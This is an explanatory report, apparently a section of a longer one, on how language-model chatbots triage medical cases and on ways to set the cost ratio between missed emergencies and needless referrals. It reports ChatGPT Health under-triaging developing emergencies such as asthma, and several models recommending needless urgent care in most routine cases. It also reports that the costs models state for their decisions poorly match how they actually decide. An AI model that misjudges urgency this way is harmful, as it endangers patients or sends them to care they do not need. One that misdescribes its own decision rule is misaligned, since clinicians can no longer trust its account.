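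The program accepted a diagnosis for 78.8% of 367 patients with abdominal pain, using an average of 0.68 tests, and 16.9% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong. When the model decided when to stop, it diagnosed every patient, using an average of 1.53 tests, and 30.8% of the diagnoses were wrong. Part of the improvement comes from passing difficult patients to a clinician. Wu and Rus call the results exploratory because they had already seen the answers for these patients. The program also met its targets in only 6 of 20 repeats with different splits of the development data. The error rate counts a missed emergency the same as any other wrong diagnosis.

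When Wu and Rus made the model run every available test, its error rate rose from 28.3% with the patient's history alone to 34.3%. Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, because a perfect reasoner can ignore results that don't help, but this model evidently couldn't. If a designer set the charge for each test by what a perfect reasoner would gain from it, this model would order too many tests.

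## The cost ratios current models act on, and setting them at use

A patient who asks a chatbot about a tight chest can't tell what cost ratio its advice reflects, and the company that trained it may not know either. Researchers can estimate the ratio by giving a model many cases and comparing the risks it reports with the advice it gives. They can also test whether a hospital could change the ratio without retraining the model.

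### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers' medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 clinical scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with examination findings or test results added. They gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 vignettes in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each of its 960 replies.

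Three physicians independently chose the correct level for each vignette. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level:

| Correct level | Replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The product under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home (65%), mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

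The 52% figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The product under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 replies about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In one asthma reply, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in another 128 replies about textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. Including those replies lowers the miss rate to 17%. The test therefore shows a dangerous failure on emergencies that are still developing, but it doesn't measure how often the product misses emergencies in general.

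Borderline cases give broader evidence that the product tends to steer patients away from hospital. When the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, the product chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Its advice on borderline cases changed more often when friends or family offered reassurance (32 of 240 comparisons, against 8 of 240 without reassurance), but only about half of all these changes were towards less urgent care.

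Adding test results cut over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, but that difference could be due to chance. People at home seldom have test results, so the over-triage rate for many of them would be closer to 95%.

Test results also affected a separate safeguard, a banner that offers a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 replies when the message also included normal blood results.

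Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the product to pick one level could hide more careful advice. In an ordinary chat, it might have told the patient with asthma to see a doctor the next day but go to hospital immediately if the inhaler stopped helping. They also tested the product at only one point in time.

### Tests in which models over-triage

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) let models answer in their own words. They rebuilt real medical dialogues as short series of patient messages and tested 11 models at 269 points in them. GPT-5.5 sorted each reply into one of four actions: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Urgent care was correct at 51 of the 269 points. Hua and colleagues ran the test once with the patient's words alone and once with an added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives both errors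 for six of the models.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Needless urgent advice, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | Needless urgent advice, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
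| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 37.3% | 6.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% | 56.9% | 0.5% |

Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 Mini caught 20 more urgent cases than Gemini Pro but gave 52 more patients needless urgent advice. It is therefore better if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

Asking for safe advice didn't reliably make models more cautious. Five of the 11 models missed more urgent cases with the instruction, including Gemini Flash Lite, which missed 10 of the 51 instead of 3. Reply length may explain some of the change. Hua and colleagues capped replies at 300 tokens (roughly 225 words), which may have affected 14% of replies without the instruction but only 4% with it.

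The over-triage rate is much higher if any unneeded appointment counts as over-triage. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 57% of cases where the patient needed only self-care or another question.

Chatbots leaned even more strongly towards caution in psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They over-triaged 54% of routine cases, 80% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, and 48% of cases that needed one within 24 to 48 hours. Over-triage accounted for 763 of their 786 errors. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as they would if they differed mainly in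 their thresholds. They still leaned towards caution when asked for a one-sentence recommendation without definitions of the urgency levels.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Its published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often physicians and models missed a needed in-person visit or recommended a needless one, assuming that about 85% of patients needed a visit. Physicians missed about 5% of the patients who needed a visit and recommended one for about 10% of those who didn't. Llama-3.3-70B missed only 1% or 2% but recommended visits for about 60% of patients who didn't need one. GPT-4o did better than the physicians on both errors, at about 3% and 6%.

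On some subjects, models can under-triage more often than they over-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of 150 responses and over-triaged 7.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 9.3% and over-triaged 6.7%, while ChatGPT-5.5's rates were nearly equal, at 4.7% and 5.3%.

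### Recovering a cost ratio from advice

Error rates alone don't show a model's cost ratio, because a model may miss an emergency either by underestimating the risk or by accepting too much of it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these causes by asking about each case twice. In one query they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In the other, which didn't include the first answer, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now.

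They then looked for the probability at which a model switched from "no" to "yes". If a model refers patients whenever it puts their risk above 5%, its cost ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A switch at 50% would mean a ratio of 1. A switch at 80% would mean a ratio of 0.25, so the model would be treating an unnecessary referral as four times as bad as a missed emergency.

In practice, a model's answers don't switch to referral at a single probability. It may refer one patient at 4% and keep another at home at 7%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve to estimate the chance of referral at each stated probability, and took the point where that chance was one half as the threshold. The method doesn't require the correct answers because it compares a model's referrals only with its own stated probabilities.

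The team applied it to 1,248 cases from the ChatGPT Health test, including borderline and textbook ones. They tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash), all at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 18 configurations. When no ratio was stated, the recovered ratios moderately to strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies. They varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a developer who turns reasoning down to save money could change the cost ratio by accident.

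A single cost ratio described most decisions. Across models and instructions, 80% to 100% of decisions generally matched the rule of referring everyone above the recovered threshold.

The team used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases. This is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 576 cases that excluded the borderline emergencies, all 18 configurations scored between 0.95 and 1. When the team used all 1,248 cases and counted borderline ones as emergencies, scores fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because all 64 emergencies in the smaller set are versions of two cases, one of asthma and one of ketoacidosis.

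A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. (Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 8 in 100 patients given a risk of 8% have an emergency.) Poor calibration can make a recovered ratio misleading. Suppose a model starts referring patients at a probability of 10%, but half the patients it gives that probability have an emergency. Its recovered ratio is 9, which looks cautious, but it sends patients to hospital only when their real risk reaches 50%, so in practice it treats the two errors as equal.

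### Why the product was less cautious than the models

ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, yet it behaved very differently from the models in this study. In the 576-case set, it caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of patients without emergencies to an emergency department. The models the team compared it with, all at high reasoning effort, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the patients without one. Even a model that caught only 94% and sent 28% would do better than ChatGPT Health at any cost ratio above about 3.

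Yamin, Kelly and colleagues attribute much of the product's under-triage to an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. Their evidence is that GPT-5-mini ranked the cases well, and that telling it a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50%, without adding unnecessary referrals.

The improvement brought no extra false alarms, which also counts against a pure threshold explanation. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms, so this result suggests that something else was wrong too. The team's own comparison supports this. At the product's false-alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the product did, though the gap was much smaller on the full set of cases. The team suggests that the product may not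 have followed any single cost ratio.

The smaller set has only two emergency scenarios, so misjudging one asthma attack can halve the share of emergencies caught, whatever the threshold. A general reluctance to refer would fit the product's choices in borderline cases, but it would be hard to reconcile with its perfect record on textbook emergencies. It also doesn't explain why the product over-triaged so many patients who could have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a bias towards the middle of the scale, which would produce both under-triage and over-triage.

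The two studies also used different questions. The product could choose "a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", while the models had to answer yes or no to emergency care, with no middle option for a borderline patient. This probably explains only part of the difference, because the psychiatric chatbots could also choose an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and still caught 94% of emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies on the same test as ChatGPT Health.

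OpenAI hasn't disclosed the product's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or its safeguards, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the system prompt, the safeguards or the model. A hospital that wants to know a product's cost ratio has to test the product itself, because the underlying model's ratio may be quite different.

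### Stating the ratio in the instruction

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues then gave the models a cost for each of the two errors and told them to minimise the expected cost. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. At 1:100, an unnecessary referral is 100 times as bad as a miss, so a model should refer only patients with a risk above 99%. At 100:1, it should refer anyone with a risk above 1%.

GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated cost ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1. Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results.

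An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), had less success. It used diagnosis tasks involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants, in which the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. When the researchers specified the costs, the recovered ratios usually moved towards the specified values, but some overshot and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. The option to defer makes this task harder than a yes-or-no referral, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

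The team also asked the models what costs they were using, but the answers predicted their decisions poorly, so asking a model is an unreliable way for a hospital to learn its cost ratio. The stated costs matched 24% to 60% of decisions, depending on the model and on whether the question concerned the task in general or a particular patient. Choosing at random among the three options would match about a third. The costs recovered from the models' decisions matched 61% to 82%, though this comparison favours them because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. The stated costs often put a miss further above a false alarm than the recovered costs did.

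In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes. They stated 11 cost ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings, then tested what information they could recover from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

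The activations showed which error the prompt described as worse, although in the early layers this may reflect only the different words in the prompts. They also separated women with and without diabetes about as well as standard statistical models do. But the final answers used the costs correctly in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording, which were the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original wording. In most of the other combinations, a larger number moved the answer in the same direction whether it described the cost of a miss or of a false alarm. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis "X-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", raising X made Qwen-2.5-32B more likely to answer "low risk".

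These older models answered without reasoning first, so their failure is consistent with the results for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning off. It also shows why a hospital should test an instruction in several wordings. Without any stated cost, all four models favoured "high risk", giving that label to 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes and 51% to 72% of those without it.

### Applying a threshold outside the model

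A hospital can ask the model only for the probability of an emergency and have a separate program apply the cost ratio by comparing that probability with a threshold. At a cost ratio of 20, the program would refer anyone with a probability above 4.8%.

This works directly only if the probabilities are well calibrated. A model that consistently reported a quarter of the true risk would give the man with the tight chest 2% instead of 8%, and the program would keep him at home. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest using local cases that clinicians have already reviewed to choose the threshold. The hospital adds up the cost of the errors each possible threshold would have produced and picks the one with the lowest total. In this example, the best threshold on the model's scale would be about 1.2%, so the man would go to hospital. The decisions would be right even though the probabilities were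 still wrong, as long as the model gave higher numbers to patients at higher risk.

The psychiatric study offers some evidence that this kind of correction works. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases similarly but set different cutoffs between levels. They fitted a rule for each chatbot to correct its levels, then applied the same rules to new messages. Accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. But the new messages described the same patients, so it is unclear whether the correction would work for new patients. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues likewise chose their best thresholds using the cases on which they plotted the results, which makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

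The small number of emergencies in the local sample is likely to be a bigger problem. If 6% of patients have one, as in the Medicaid messages, 200 reviewed cases would contain only 12. A threshold that caught all 12 could still miss more than a fifth of emergencies in future patients. A hospital could add past emergencies to the sample, but it would then have to reduce their weight to reflect how rare they are.

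Changing the threshold cannot correct a bad ranking. If a model gives a developing asthma attack a lower probability of needing hospital care than a sore throat, any threshold that sends the asthma patient to hospital also sends the patient with the sore throat. Wording can also change the ranking, so a patient who writes "maybe" more often could cross a threshold without being any more or less ill. When Gourabathina and colleagues changed a patient's tone or gender in cases where physicians' majority advice stayed the same, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell by 16 percentage points.

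### Rewarding calibrated probabilities

Training can improve the probabilities that an external threshold depends on. One method is to reward a model with the Brier score, which compares its stated probability c with what happened:

Reward = −(c − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the patient had an emergency and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. For the man with the 8% risk, the expected penalty is 0.0736 if the model states 8%, 0.0800 if it states 0%, and 0.2500 if it states 50%. The penalty therefore rewards reporting the true risk, and nobody has to choose a cost ratio during training. Each hospital can apply its own ratio to the result.

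Damani and colleagues proposed a related reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and its confidence, and earns 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between that number and its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. For the man with the tight chest, muscle strain would earn 0.70² = 0.49 and heart attack 0.05² = 0.0025, so the model would still name muscle strain. Its 70% confidence would show that it might be wrong, but not whether the remaining 30% was mostly harmless reflux or mostly torn aortas. For triage, the designer should score the model's stated probability of an emergency directly.

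The Brier score also only weakly penalizes errors at the low probabilities that matter most in triage. If a patient's true risk is 8%, stating 1% adds only 0.005 to the expected penalty, yet a hospital with a cost ratio of 20 would send a patient with an 8% risk to the emergency department and keep one with a 1% risk at home. A logarithmic score penalizes this mistake about 20 times as much, but it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an actual emergency, so a designer would have to cap the penalty to keep training stable.

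GRPO can also undo the calibration. Suppose the rollouts for one message state slightly different probabilities, all near 8%. The Brier score pushes the stated probability up in an emergency about 11.5 times as strongly as it pushes it down in a harmless case, which makes up for emergencies being rarer. GRPO cancels that difference when it divides by each group's standard deviation, just as it cancels a larger penalty for a miss. The stated probability then drifts towards zero. This would explain the overconfidence reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*.

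Calibration also depends on the mix of patients, so a model trained mostly on dangerous cases would overstate the risk for ordinary users. Asking a model how sure it is, without training it to answer well, seems of little use. In the psychiatric study, 96% of confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies.

### Choosing where to set the ratio

A reward can influence the whole consultation, including which questions a model asks and which symptoms it detects. But a ratio set in training applies to every user, from a crowded city hospital to a remote clinic, until the company retrains the model. The instructions or safeguards in a finished product might still change that ratio. The training algorithm may also have cancelled the designer's penalty, so the company has to check the ratio after training by inferring it from the model's advice.

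An instruction takes minutes to change, and patients and clinics can write their own. Instructions suit large models that reason before answering, if someone has tested the exact wording on the product in use. But a model that follows instructions closely will also follow bad ones. At a stated ratio of 1:100, it would tell almost everyone to stay home, including patients who were more likely than not to have an emergency. A company that lets clinics set the ratio needs to limit the range they can choose from.

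An external threshold is the easiest of the three to audit, because the same probability always leads to the same decision and the hospital can record both. It also protects against a model that can describe the costs correctly but doesn't apply them. But it controls only the decision. If the program refers a patient whom the model has just described as probably fine, the model has to explain the referral without contradicting itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that giving a model its own earlier probability made its decisions more consistent but also changed the costs it acted on. The program should therefore make the decision before the model writes the explanation.

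The three methods can be combined. A company could train a model to ask useful questions and report calibrated probabilities, and each hospital could then set the threshold. A company could also state a different ratio in each training case and penalize errors by that ratio, which might teach the model to follow instructions more precisely. None of these studies tested either combination.

A threshold also can't make up for information the model didn't ask for. In *CARE-BENCH*, when the right action was to ask for more information, models did so only 19% of the time on their own and 33.5% with the added instruction. At a cost ratio of 20, a program given only the tight-chest message would send every such man to hospital. If the model first asked the question about stairs, the same program could keep most of the well men at home, though it would miss some emergencies.
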